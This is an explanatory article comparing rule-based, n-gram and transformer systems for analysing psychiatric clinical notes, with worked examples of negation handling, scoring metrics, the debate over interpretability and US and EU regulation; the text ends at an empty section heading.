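# Interpretability versus accuracy in clinical text analysis: why rule-based and n-gram systems are still used in mental health

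## How rule-based, n-gram and transformer systems read a psychiatric note

Clinical text analysis uses software to find information in text from clinicians and patients, such as progress notes, discharge summaries, referral letters, interview transcripts and messages. In mental health, researchers use it to count symptoms across thousands of records, and some have tried using it to identify patients at risk of suicide. The programs fall into three broad families. A rule-based system labels text using hand-written word lists and patterns. An n-gram model learns a weight for each word or short phrase from examples, then adds up the weights. A transformer is a neural network that processes words in context; the large language models (LLMs) behind chatbots are very large transformers.

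A person can trace how a rule-based system or a small n-gram model gets from the words in a note to a label. No one can do this by hand with a transformer, which has millions or billions of weights, but transformers cope much better with wording their developers didn't foresee. Hand-written rules are still common. In *Natural Language Processing Applied to Psychiatric Clinical Notes*, Rao, Chen and colleagues (2026) reviewed 101 studies from 2021 to 2025 and found such rules, alone or combined with a learned model, in 70 of them. Whether this reflects good judgement or habit depends on how much accuracy the rules give up and how valuable it is to be able to check how a program reached its answer.

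### Why psychiatry depends on free text

An electronic health record holds structured data, such as diagnostic codes, tick boxes and laboratory values, and free text typed by clinicians. A diabetes clinic can learn a good deal from the structured data alone, but psychiatry has few laboratory values to record. Jackson, Patel and colleagues (2017) explain in *Natural language processing to extract symptoms of severe mental illness* that many mental disorders lack genetic or other objective tests, so clinicians depend on close observation of the patient and usually record symptoms in prose. Standard rating scales have not proved feasible in routine practice outside specialist services. The diagnosis does not supply the missing detail either, since a person diagnosed with schizophrenia may have all, many or very few of its symptoms at a given time.

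Jackson and colleagues worked with CRIS, a research copy of the records of the South London and Maudsley NHS Foundation Trust, one of Europe's largest mental health providers. *Don't Let Notes Be Misunderstood* (Gkotsis, Velupillai and colleagues, 2016) reports that by 2016 CRIS covered about 226,000 patients and 18.6 million documents with free text, 783,000 of which contained a word beginning "suicid". According to *Applied natural language processing in mental health big data* (Stewart and Velupillai, 2020), the treatments, symptoms and social circumstances described in such text were "invisible" to research until software extracted them.

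Clinicians often leave out codes for suicidal behaviour. In *Children and Young People Presenting in a Pediatric Emergency Department*, all the patients were young people in north-west England whose primary diagnosis on arrival was suicidal ideation, but staff used the code for suicidal thoughts 10% of the time and most often chose "social problems". Zhong, Karlson and colleagues (2018) measured how many cases codes miss in a Boston hospital network in *Screening pregnant women for suicidal behavior in electronic medical records*. Codes identified 196 women as having suicidal behaviour during or soon after pregnancy, and a check of 50 charts suggested that about 149 of them were real cases. The researchers then ran software over the notes of 5,282 of the roughly 273,000 women without such a code. It flagged 486, and a check of 100 charts suggested that about 146 of them were real cases. The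 notes of this sample therefore yielded nearly as many cases as the codes had for the whole network, but about seven in ten of the software's flags were wrong. Much of what follows explains why a program that finds the right word can still reach the wrong conclusion.

### Extraction and prediction

Reading a note can mean extraction or prediction. Extraction means finding what the note states, such as a recorded overdose. Prediction means using the text to judge something it does not state about the patient's condition or future, such as whether they will self-harm in the next six months. A second reader can check an extraction against the note, but checking a prediction requires later events or a separate assessment.

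The same software can perform very differently when detecting self-harm and when predicting it. Bunnell, Tsalatsanis and colleagues (2025), in *Automated detection and prediction of suicidal behavior from clinical notes*, trained neural networks of an older design than the transformer on records from a Florida university hospital. The networks separated patients who had harmed themselves from those who had not with an AUC of 0.99 when given notes from within a day of the episode, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. The same designs reached 0.81 to 0.82 with notes from one to six months before the episode. Notes from an emergency visit for self-harm largely reveal what happened, while a routine note from months earlier may contain only hints.

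Extraction also requires deciding what counts as a statement. Jackson and colleagues looked for symptoms that a clinician had named. They counted the word "hallucination" but not a description of a man hearing his neighbour through the wall, even if a psychiatrist might plainly recognise the symptom. A program that goes beyond named symptoms is interpreting the note, so its errors are harder to settle by checking the text.

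An invented note of two sentences will serve for all three kinds of system:

"Denies suicidal thoughts. Brother took an overdose in 2019."

If the extraction question is whether the note records suicidal thoughts or self-harm by the patient, the answer is no. The brother is still relevant to predicting the patient's risk, because clinicians count suicidal behaviour in the family as a risk factor. The word "overdose" could therefore reasonably raise the predicted risk, but a system must not extract from it that the patient took one.

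### Rules: matching words, then checking their context

A rule-based system begins with a lexicon, the list of words and phrases it looks for. Entries often end in a wildcard, so "hallucinat*" matches both "hallucinations" and "hallucinating". In the invented note, a lexicon for suicidality matches "suicidal thoughts" and "overdose". A program that only matched terms would wrongly report both as findings.

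The standard way to handle negations such as "denies" is NegEx, a method that Chapman, Bridewell and colleagues (2001) published in *A Simple Algorithm for Identifying Negated Findings and Diseases in Discharge Summaries*. After the program has marked the medical terms in a sentence, NegEx searches for phrases such as "no", "without", "denies" and "no evidence of". If at most five words separate the phrase from a medical term after it, NegEx marks the term as absent. A few phrases, such as "unlikely", negate a term that comes before them. NegEx also has a list of phrases to ignore because they only look like negations, such as "gram negative". The original version had 35 phrases in all.

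Chapman and colleagues tested NegEx on 1,000 sentences from the discharge summaries of intensive care patients and compared its output with physicians' readings. When NegEx marked a finding as absent, it was right 84.5% of the time, and it identified 77.8% of the findings that the physicians considered absent. Three phrases ("no", "without" and "no evidence of") accounted for 82% of the findings it correctly marked as absent. "Denies" occurred seven times and led to a correct result each time. "Versus", which the developers had put on the list by mistake, led to an error all 16 times, which they could see by sorting the errors by phrase.

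The mention of the brother requires a further step. *ConText* (Chapman, Chu and Dowling, 2007) extended the approach from whether a condition is present to who has it and when. It assumes by default that every finding is affirmed, recent, and belongs to the patient. Trigger words change these defaults. "Mother" or "father" assigns the condition to someone else, "history" moves it into the past, and "return if" makes it hypothetical. A trigger normally applies to the rest of the sentence, but a termination word can end its reach earlier. In "Mother has CHF and patient presents with chest pain", the word "patient" ends the reach of "mother", so the chest pain is assigned to the patient. *ContextD*, which describes a version for Dutch records, notes that some triggers follow the condition, as in "viral infection is ruled out".

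With "brother" among the family triggers, a clinician could read the program's whole working on the invented note:

| Step | What the program finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lexicon | "suicidal thoughts" in sentence 1, "overdose" in sentence 2 | Two findings to check |
| Negation | "Denies" directly before "suicidal thoughts"; no trigger in sentence 2 | Suicidal thoughts absent; overdose affirmed |
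| Person | No family word in sentence 1; "Brother" before "overdose" | Suicidal thoughts: patient; overdose: someone else |
| Time | No time word in sentence 1; "in 2019" in sentence 2 | Suicidal thoughts: recent; overdose: past |
| Output | No finding both affirmed and about the patient | Nothing to report |

ConText's published time triggers include "history", "previous" and durations such as "for the last 3 weeks", but no bare year, so the unmodified program would label the overdose as recent. That does no harm here, since it was the brother who overdosed. In a note that read "Took an overdose in 2019", it would wrongly record a recent overdose by the patient. Adding one pattern for calendar years fixes this, and anyone who reads the trace can see where to add it.

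Punctuation can change the result. If the clinician had typed a comma after "thoughts", the program would have treated the whole note as one sentence, with four tokens between "denies" and "overdose" (NegEx counts a matched phrase such as "suicidal thoughts" as one). That is within NegEx's limit of five, so it would have marked the brother's overdose as something that never happened. ConText, whose triggers run to the end of the sentence, would have done the same. Hurried notes contain many such run-ons. When Gkotsis and colleagues split psychiatric records into sentences automatically, a few of the resulting sentences were more than 300 words long.

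Their solution was to use grammar instead of distance. A parser, a program that works out sentence structure, represents each sentence as a tree. The method starts from the word "suicide", removes clauses that cannot affect it, and counts the negation words in what remains. An odd number generally means that the clinician is denying suicidality, and an even number that the negatives cancel out. The rules are still explicit, though following the tree would take a clinician some effort.

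In a 2007 test on emergency department reports for patients with respiratory illness, ConText handled negation well, with 97% precision and 97% recall, but it found only about two thirds of the conditions that belonged to the past. Only eight of the 1,620 conditions belonged to someone other than the patient, and ConText missed four, two of them because "family history" was not on its list of trigger phrases. Eight cases are too few to show how it would do in psychiatry, where clinicians often write about relatives. ConText is still widely used, and *A Case Demonstration of the Open Health Natural Language Processing Toolkit* reports no clear evidence that statistical methods do this job better.

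Patra, Lepow and colleagues (2024), in *Extracting Social Support and Social Isolation Information from Clinical Psychiatry Notes*, say that a rule-based system has no "black box" because its builder specifies exactly what it includes and excludes. But they also say it is exceedingly difficult to list every term and to write a rule for every context in which the term might occur.

### N-grams: adding up weights

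An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words. "Overdose" is a one-word n-gram, and "suicidal thoughts" is a two-word n-gram. An n-gram model turns a note into a list of its n-grams, each with a number, and learns from labelled examples how much weight to give each one.

The number is often a TF-IDF score, short for term frequency times inverse document frequency. For a term t in a note d:

tf-idf(t, d) = tf(t, d) × ln(N / df(t))

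Here tf(t, d) is the number of times the term occurs in the note, N is the number of notes in the collection, and df(t) is the number of notes that contain the term. The logarithm gives less weight to common words. In the London records "suicid*" occurred in 783,000 of 18.6 million documents, so one mention would score ln(23.8), or about 3.2. A word found in nine out of ten notes would score about 0.1.

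A common way to combine the scores is logistic regression. The model multiplies each score x by a weight w, adds the products to a starting value called the intercept, and converts the total z into a probability:

z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

p = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

A total of zero gives a probability of one half. Training finds the weights that make the probabilities best fit the labels people gave to a set of notes.

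Suppose a hospital has trained such a model to flag notes that record the patient's suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The weights below are invented. To keep the sum short, every term in the note has a score of 1, whereas a real model would use TF-IDF values.

| Term in the note | Weight | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Intercept | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| "overdose" | +2.4 | 0.4 |
| "suicidal thoughts" | +1.8 | 2.2 |
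| "denies" | −0.9 | 1.3 |
| "brother" | −0.4 | 0.9 |

With z = 0.9 the probability is 0.71, so a hospital that flags everything above 0.5 would wrongly flag this patient. This happens because, as the table shows, "overdose" multiplies the odds by e^2.4, about eleven, while "brother" reduces them by only a third. The model cannot link the two words. It has learned that notes containing "brother" are slightly less often about the patient's own self-harm, and it applies that small reduction to the whole note.

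The fault is easier to see if we swap two words: "Brother denies suicidal thoughts. Took an overdose in 2019." In this version the patient took the overdose, but the terms are the same, so the model still gives the note a score of 0.71. Bunnell and colleagues describe this limitation in models that use single words, which may misclassify a note containing "not suicidal", although the other words in a long note often make up for it.

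Longer n-grams help somewhat. If the model also had the three-word term "denies suicidal thoughts" with a weight of −2.5, the total would fall to −1.6 and the probability to 0.17. The brother's overdose is harder to handle. Linking it to him takes the four-word term "brother took an overdose", but notes may instead use "brother overdosed", "his brother had taken an overdose" or dozens of other phrasings, each too rare in the training notes for the model to learn a reliable weight.

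Visible weights can be misread. The −0.9 on "denies" may only reflect that clinicians write the word in routine checks of patients who are well, and does not mean that the model can interpret denial. A list of influential words can still be informative. Bunnell and colleagues ranked the word stems that most influenced a random forest, a model that takes a vote among many decision trees, when it was used to detect self-harm. After "ed" (emergency department) and "suicid" came "act", "ba" and "baker", which probably refer to the Baker Act, Florida's law on emergency detention for mental health examination. A hospital in another state could tell from the list alone that part of what the model had learned would be useless there.

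### Transformers: a word's meaning depends on its neighbours

A transformer cuts the note into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each, that is, a list of several hundred numbers. At this point "overdose" has the same vector in every note. The network also adds a signal for each token's position, so that order counts. Then it passes the vectors through a stack of layers, and in each layer an operation called attention rebuilds every token's vector out of the vectors of the whole text:

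attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

For each token, the network computes a query, a key and a value, which are all vectors. Q, K and V hold these vectors for the whole note, and d is the length of a key. The network compares the query for "overdose" with the key for every token in the note. The softmax function turns the comparisons into weights that add up to one, and the new vector for "overdose" is the weighted sum of all the values. If "brother" gets a large weight, the vector for "overdose" differs from the one it would have had in "Took an overdose in 2019". Later layers repeat the operation on vectors that already combine information from several tokens. Stewart and Velupillai call the results contextual embeddings and expect them to need less labelling for each new clinical use.

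BERT, a widely used transformer for classifying text, puts a special marker at the start of the text and uses the vector for that marker after the last layer as a summary of the whole note. The standard version has 12 layers, vectors of 768 numbers and about 110 million weights. It is first trained on a large body of general text, and a hospital or research group then trains it further, or fine-tunes it, on labelled notes. To classify a note, BERT uses the same formula as the n-gram model. It multiplies each of the 768 numbers by a weight, adds the results and converts the total to a probability.

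The weights in the transformer's last layer can be inspected, but they apply to 768 unnamed numbers, each of which depends on every word in the note, whereas the n-gram model had a weight for "overdose". Weights in earlier layers do not belong to particular words either, because the network applies the same ones to every token. The attention shares show how much "overdose" drew on "brother" in a given layer, but not whether "brother" pushed the answer up or down. The standard BERT also computes 144 sets of these shares for each note, most of them over vectors that earlier layers have already blended.

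Developers often use transformers for the tasks that ConText does with triggers. Rao and colleagues describe a system in which one BERT model finds diagnoses, drugs, doses, symptoms and substance use in psychiatric records, and another classifies each item as current, past or absent, and as the patient's or a relative's. LLMs need less preparation. Patra and colleagues gave theirs an instruction, a passage from a note, a question and three permitted answers ("yes", "no" and "not relevant"). They had to split each note into sentences because their model accepted only 512 tokens, far fewer than current LLMs do. Its first scores were poor, and they improved them by fine-tuning the model on synthetic examples.

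A good transformer should have little trouble with the invented note in either order. However, it cannot supply an equivalent of the tables above. If it flagged the patient wrongly, a clinician could see the error but would have no line in a table to correct.

### Interpretable models and explanations after the fact

A model is interpretable if a person can follow its computation from input to output. A rule-based system's trace and an n-gram model's sum of weights both meet this definition, since each fully determines the answer. Interpretability is a matter of degree. ConText used 125 triggers for negation alone, and a person can follow an n-gram model with 50,000 terms only one note at a time. Many systems are partly interpretable. The London symptom extractors, for example, feed ConText's results and the surrounding words into a trained classifier.

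A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's output that a separate method produces afterwards. SHAP and LIME, the best-known such methods, change or remove parts of the input, measure how the output changes, and give each word a score. The result can look just like the n-gram model's table of weights, but the two differ in faithfulness, which is how closely an explanation matches what the model computed. Removing "brother" from the note raises the n-gram model's total by exactly 0.4, as the word's weight implies, and the probability goes from 0.71 to 0.79. Removing "brother" from the transformer's input makes the network recompute every vector for a different note, "Took an overdose in 2019", which means something different about the patient. The change in output shows how the network responds to two different texts, so using it to explain the original answer requires a further inference,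 which may be wrong.

### Scoring a system

Researchers measure these systems against a gold standard, a set of texts that human experts have labelled. Gkotsis and colleagues built one from 6,066 sentences containing "suicid*". In 3,125 of them, the clinician was denying suicidality, so a search for the word alone would wrongly flag just over half the sentences. Two annotators agreed on 97.9% of the sentences that both had read, by following a narrow instruction to go by the wording and disregard the clinical meaning. A sentence such as "low risk of suicide based on current mental state" counts as a positive mention because it contains no negation word, though a clinician might well take it as reassurance. A system can therefore score well against these labels and still miss the clinical meaning.

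The study compared the grammar-tree method with pyConTextNLP, a version of ConText, run with NegEx's phrase list. In the counts below, a positive case is a genuine mention of suicidality that is not denied.

| | Found | Falsely flagged | Missed | Rightly passed over | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar tree | 2,782 | 331 | 159 | 2,794 | 0.894 | 0.946 | 0.919 |
| pyConTextNLP | 2,733 | 172 | 208 | 2,953 | 0.941 | 0.929 | 0.935 |

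Precision is the share of flagged cases that are right, which for the grammar tree is 2,782 out of 3,113. Recall is the share of true cases that the system finds, here 2,782 out of 2,941. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and it falls sharply if either is low. The ConText version has the higher F1, but the grammar tree found 49 more real mentions, along with 159 more false ones. A team looking for patients in danger might gladly accept the extra false ones.

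The right balance between precision and recall depends on the use. Jackson and colleagues favoured precision because clinicians repeat themselves from note to note, so a symptom the software misses in one note will probably appear in another. For suicide prediction, Bunnell and colleagues argue for recall, even if it means more false alarms.

AUC is the probability that a model scores a random true case above a random non-case. Suppose two patients who later harmed themselves get scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three patients who didn't harm themselves get 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. The true case scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. AUC needs graded scores. A rule-based system that outputs only yes or no doesn't produce them, so comparisons between rules and learned models usually report F1.

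Precision and F1 measured in a study don't carry over to a clinic where the condition is rarer. In the prediction test by Bunnell and colleagues, one patient in three went on to self-harm, because the researchers picked two comparison patients for every case. The network with the highest AUC found 56% of the cases and wrongly flagged 9% of the other patients, for a precision of 0.76. If those two rates held in a population where one patient in a hundred will self-harm, the AUC would be unchanged, but precision would drop to about 0.06, meaning about 94 of every 100 alerts would be false.

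## The argument for models a clinician can check

People who prefer rules and word weights in psychiatry usually argue that clinicians are responsible for their decisions about patients, even when software informs them. The clinician or the hospital must therefore be able to audit the software's output, which means checking what produced it, whether that basis is sound, and what to change if it is not. The audit needs the factors the model actually used, because a plausible explanation that played no part in the computation cannot expose a fault in it. Supporters of these methods conclude that only an interpretable model guarantees that its explanation shows those factors.

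Rudin (2018), a computer scientist at Duke University, makes the best-known case for the last two steps in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, urging developers to build interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. Rudin calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for anyone to understand or if its owner keeps it secret. By this definition, a simple rule-based system is a black box if the vendor hides its word list from the hospital that buys it.

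In *Explainable artificial intelligence for mental health through transparency and interpretability for understandability*, Joyce, Kormilitzin and colleagues (2023), most of them psychiatrists at Oxford, divide a model into two parts. The first turns the input into features, and the second turns the features into an answer. The features are transparent if they correspond to how clinicians understand the same information. The second part is interpretable if it meets at least one of three tests: a person can state the computation, its parameters have a clinical meaning, or a display lets the user explore how the answer changes with the input. Logistic regression meets all three. By this standard, the word "denies", with its weight, is a transparent feature, while the 768 unnamed numbers that BERT computes for a note are not transparent.

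The display test is weaker than any standard Rudin would accept. A neural network with a good interactive screen could pass it, but Rudin would call the display a summary of the model's predictions. Joyce and colleagues nevertheless expect developers of complex models to rely on this test. Their framework also has little to do with text so far. They surveyed 15 studies that claimed to offer explainable AI in mental health and grouped them under brain imaging, questionnaires and physiological signals. Eight did not define explainable AI, and six did not evaluate whether people could use the explanations.

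### What is different about mental health

Psychiatric diagnosis relies unusually heavily on judgement. Joyce and colleagues point out that symptoms, diagnoses and causes are linked only by probabilities. Suppose a clinic sees 90 patients with depression for every 10 with psychosis, and abnormal beliefs occur in 10% of those with depression and 80% of those with psychosis. Then 9 patients with depression and 8 with psychosis would have abnormal beliefs, so a patient with abnormal beliefs is slightly more likely to have depression. A clinician who receives only the label "psychosis" cannot tell whether the software gave the symptom too much weight or failed to account for how rare the condition is in that clinic.

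Joyce and colleagues describe DIAGNO-II, a psychiatric diagnosis program from the early 1970s whose developers compared two statistical methods with a decision tree. No method clearly performed best, and the developers chose the tree because it matched how they thought clinicians reason, ruling diagnoses in and out one at a time.

Clinical notes also record their writers' attitudes. If ward staff write "aggressive" more readily about some patients than about others who behave in the same way, a model trained on their notes will learn from the difference. An n-gram model lists the word with its weight, so a reviewer can question or delete it, whereas in a transformer the same tendency may be spread over millions of weights. But the list does not show that staff use the word unevenly. Finding that out requires comparing the system's errors across groups of patients, which few researchers do,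 although it is possible with any model. Kandeel, Abo Hamza and colleagues (2026), in *AI Applications Integrating Legal and Regulatory Perspectives in Mental Health*, reviewed 35 studies and found that seven had audited their systems for bias.

Finally, hospitals can hold some psychiatric patients against their will, and a patient who challenges a detention is entitled to more than a numerical score. The closest well-documented case is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions and that Rudin discusses. It requires more than 130 pieces of information. If staff mistype 1% of them, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error, and such errors have sometimes decided whether a defendant got bail. Rudin compares COMPAS with a model that has three rules based on age, sex and number of past offences. The simpler model was about as accurate on data from Broward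 County, Florida, and a defendant could check it by hand.

### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

The first step of the argument is fairly secure. *Exploring the Ethical Challenges of Conversational AI in Mental Health Care*, a review of research on chatbots, reports that mental health professionals must be able to show in law that their actions were reasonable. This is a reason to use models they can check only when the output informs a decision about a patient, not when researchers are counting symptoms across thousands of records.

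The philosopher Alex London disputes the second step in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), arguing that medicine accepts treatments that work for unknown reasons. Doctors have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for more than half a century without a settled account of how it works. A psychiatrist justifies the prescription by pointing to trials and regular blood tests. By the same standard, good evidence that a model is accurate would be enough to justify following it.

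One reply is that evidence about a drug carries over from one hospital to another better than evidence about a text model. Lithium is the same substance in Florida and in London, but in Florida the software of Bunnell and colleagues had apparently learned to detect self-harm partly from the name of a state law. Rudin describes a similar case in radiology, where a neural network had picked up the word "portable" on X-ray images, which described the equipment and not the patient. She says an interpretable model would have exposed the problem, "or even an explainable model", and so concedes that a post-hoc explanation can be good enough to catch a gross fault.

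Interpretable models also make it easier for a clinician to adjust for facts the software never saw. Suppose a model predicts suicide risk from the invented note about the brother's overdose, and the psychiatrist then learns by telephone that the brother has died. If an n-gram model gives "brother" a small negative weight, the psychiatrist can see that the mention lowered the score, and can raise the estimate. With a transformer, the psychiatrist can't tell whether the score already accounts for the family history, so raising it may count the history twice and leaving it alone may omit the history. Judges can face the same problem. Rudin writes that COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime, and that many judges may not know they have to allow for it themselves.

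London's standard is also demanding. Kandeel and colleagues judged only nine of their 35 studies to be at low risk of bias, meaning flaws in method that could distort the result. Most psychiatric software has far less evidence behind it than lithium does. London's objection shows that a clinician can sometimes act responsibly on advice that nobody can explain, but it is much weaker when the clinician must combine the advice with other knowledge of the patient, as is usual in psychiatry.

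### Validation instead of explanation

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (Lancet Digital Health, 2021), Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argue that current explanation methods cannot justify a decision about an individual patient, and that hospitals should rely on thorough validation, meaning tests of a system's accuracy on patients it has not seen. They largely agree with Rudin about post-hoc explanations, but they recommend more rigorous testing of whatever model developers have, whereas Rudin recommends building interpretable models.

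Validation can reveal faults that clinicians would miss by reading a model's reasons. A reason can look sensible when the output is wrong, and a difference in error rates between groups of patients shows up only in the totals. But validation doesn't identify which patients the errors affect. With a rare outcome such as self-harm, 94 of every 100 alerts could be false. A clinic can learn that rate from validation, but a nurse still has to decide which six alerts to act on. If an alert shows the matched phrase, "Brother took an overdose", the nurse can see that it is about a relative and dismiss it in seconds.

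Validation also depends on the labels, which in psychiatry come from clinicians' judgements. If the people who labelled the test notes share the attitudes of the people who wrote them, a model that reproduces those attitudes will score well. Developers also cannot tell from a poor score what to repair, whereas NegEx's developers could trace errors to a single phrase.

Ghassemi and colleagues' objection is much stronger for extraction than for prediction. A clinician can compare an extraction with the note, so how the model reached it hardly matters, and a transformer's finding is as easy to check as a rule's. This check catches only false findings, not missed ones, because the clinician looks only at what the system found. To judge a prediction, the clinician has only the model's reasons and its past record.

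Joyce and colleagues draw on this difference when they recommend that developers who need an opaque model for complex data use it only to produce features a clinician can understand, and make the final judgement with an interpretable model. For a psychiatric note, a transformer might list "suicidal thoughts: absent" and "overdose: brother, 2019", and a short sum of points might turn the list into a risk. They anticipate the objection that a handful of features may not carry enough information, and answer that the model will then stay opaque and is unlikely to be useful for high-stakes decisions. Here they assume what they need to prove, because an opaque model that was much more accurate might be very useful.

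### Whether anyone can follow thousands of weights

Rudin argues against post-hoc explanation by pointing out that an explanation that matched the original model in every case would be equivalent to it, making the original unnecessary. Any explanation simpler than the model must therefore differ from it somewhere. Rudin also argues that if an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong 10% of the time, so one can trust neither the explanation nor the model. That conclusion is too strong, because clinicians rely on many tests with similar error rates, provided they know the rate.

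Rudin's better point is that an explanation can agree with a model almost perfectly and still give the wrong reasons. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple formula to COMPAS recidivism scores, found that the formula depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use only other facts, such as age and criminal history, that are correlated with race. A formula that includes race could then match the scores closely even though COMPAS never used race. The difference affects the remedy, because deleting race as an input would not remove an influence that came through criminal history. Only experiments can show how often explanation methods mislead in this way on clinical text.

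The computer scientist Zachary Lipton argues in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) that a linear model with thousands of features is no easier to understand than a neural network. Defenders of simple models in psychiatry partly agree. Joyce and colleagues accept that clinicians may struggle to examine even a linear model's parameters, and Rudin cites the old finding that people can handle seven items at once, give or take two.

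Rudin replies that a large model can still give a small explanation for each prediction. This works well for rules, because a typical sentence contains only one or two of ConText's triggers and a clinician needs to look only at those. It works less well for n-gram models. A long note may contain several hundred weighted terms, and the ten largest may contribute less to the total than the hundreds of small ones that a summary would leave out. The sum is still exactly what the model computed, so the guarantee in the fourth step holds, but a busy clinician may be unable to use it, and on that point Lipton is right about many n-gram models.

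Developers can also force a model to be small. Rudin describes training that searches for the model with the lowest value of

(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)

where λ is the accuracy the developers would give up to have one rule fewer. If λ is 0.01 and there are 5,000 training notes, a rule earns its place only if it corrects at least 50 more notes than it spoils. That suits a table of ages and convictions. It is hard on language, where few phrasings are common enough to earn a place.

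Rudin's claim that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is a myth needs most care when applied to free text, because she makes it chiefly for structured data with meaningful features. Her main example, a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, did include free-text repair tickets in its data, and the algorithms her team tried differed by at most 1% in performance. The team gained far more by examining its models to find and correct mistakes in the data. But repair tickets are very different from psychiatric assessments, and Rudin allows that some high-stakes uses may need a black box, though she had not encountered such a case.

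### What US law requires

Neither US nor EU law settles the argument in Rudin's favour. In December 2016 Congress excluded some software that advises clinicians from the legal definition of a medical device, so the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not regulate it as one. To be excluded, the software must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work on medical information, which includes symptoms and discharge summaries, and support a health professional's decision without replacing it. It must also be intended to let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations rather than rely primarily on them.

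The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), final guidance that replaced a 2022 version in January 2026, explains how a developer can meet the condition on independent review. The FDA recommends that the software or its labelling state in plain language what the product is for, what information it needs, how the developers built it, what data they used and how it performed in clinical studies. The output should also flag missing or unexpected patient information. This advice applies however complex the software is, and whether or not it is proprietary. The FDA adds that it helps a professional to see how the logic was applied to the particular patient, but it does not require this and accepts other approaches that achieve the same end.

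A developer could therefore argue that a well-documented transformer qualifies. Most of what the FDA asks for is evidence about data and performance, which is closer to what Ghassemi and colleagues want than to what Rudin wants. The FDA might not agree. *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), by the US law firm Covington, lists AI among the subjects the revision does not cover.

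The FDA does not accept that a professional can independently review advice on an urgent decision, because there is too little time and people under pressure rely more on automated suggestions. The 2026 revision moved this limit from the condition on supporting decisions to the condition on independent review, and Covington notes that the FDA still has not said when a decision counts as time-critical. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), a presentation by two FDA officials, gives two examples. The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart attack or similar events from ordinary clinical facts, but software that predicts such an event in the next 24 hours remains a regulated device. By analogy, a tool that estimates the risk of self-harm over the coming months might escape regulation,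 while one that warns staff about risk tonight would not, even if it used only ten visible rules, because the decision would still be urgent.

Software that fails these conditions is a device under FDA oversight, and a developer can seek authorisation for it even if it is a black box.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, imposes duties on "high-risk" systems. *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk*, by the law firm Taylor Wessing, explains that most medical devices that use AI fall into this class, including software that supports clinical decisions, because device law already requires an outside body to assess them. Hand-written rules may fall outside the Act because its preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules defined by people, although device law can still apply to them.

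Article 13 of the Act requires developers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for its users to interpret the output and use it appropriately, and to supply instructions that cover the system's accuracy and limits. Article 14 requires them to design the system so that the people overseeing it can interpret the output correctly, guard against relying on it too much, override it and stop it. Neither article requires an interpretable model. Article 14 refers to the interpretation tools available, which leaves room for post-hoc explanations.

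These duties do not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them in July 2026:

| Type of high-risk system | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as emergency triage of patients | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that EU safety law already covers, including medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

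A system already on the market by its compliance date is exempt from the duties unless its design changes significantly later, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The Omnibus also relaxed organisations' duty to ensure that their staff understand AI, and they now need only take measures to support that understanding. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act is too demanding on high-risk systems, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes are more cosmetic than real and mainly gave the EU more time.

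The delay is partly due to unfinished technical standards, which would spell out the duties in detail. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025 and had published only one of the standards, on quality management. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would revise device law and, according to Taylor Wessing, apply the AI Act to medical devices only to a limited extent.

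Article 86 of the AI Act lets patients ask for an explanation of the part AI played in a decision that seriously affects them, but only for uses on the Annex III list, which leaves out most medical devices. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions that software makes alone. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Methods and Omics for Mental Illness Diagnosis*, a review, reads the GDPR as requiring interpretable outputs. Rudin reads it more narrowly, as requiring an explanation without making clear whether it has to be accurate, complete or faithful to the model. These rules can still apply when a clinician is involved. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case about credit scores, that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if the people who receive it draw strongly on it.

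Rudin proposes two laws that would go further. One would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. The other, milder law would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Neither the FDA's conditions nor the AI Act imposes such a duty.

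## What mental-health services and researchers actually use

The law leaves developers free to use opaque models, but most researchers who publish on psychiatric notes still write rules by hand. Rao and colleagues sorted the 101 studies in their review by method:

| Type of system | Studies |
|---|---|
| Rule-based | 36 |
| Hybrid (rules with a learned model) | 34 |
| Neural networks, including BERT-type models | 15 |
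| Older learned models, including n-gram models | 10 |
| LLMs | 6 |

To find these studies, they searched seven databases in January 2024 and again in December 2025 for papers with terms for psychiatry, clinical records and language processing. They screened 383 records and kept studies that made a methodological contribution and applied software to English psychiatric notes, which excluded work on interviews, speech and social media. They did not grade the studies' quality. Because they searched for general terms such as "psychiatric disorder", they may have missed papers that name only one condition.

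The table shows what researchers publish, which is only a rough guide to what hospitals use. It leaves out, for example, a clinic that has used the same word list for ten years without writing about it. The table also lags behind current practice. The LLM studies that Rao and colleagues discuss all date from 2024 or later, so the six fall in the last two years of a five-year period.

### Why rules persist

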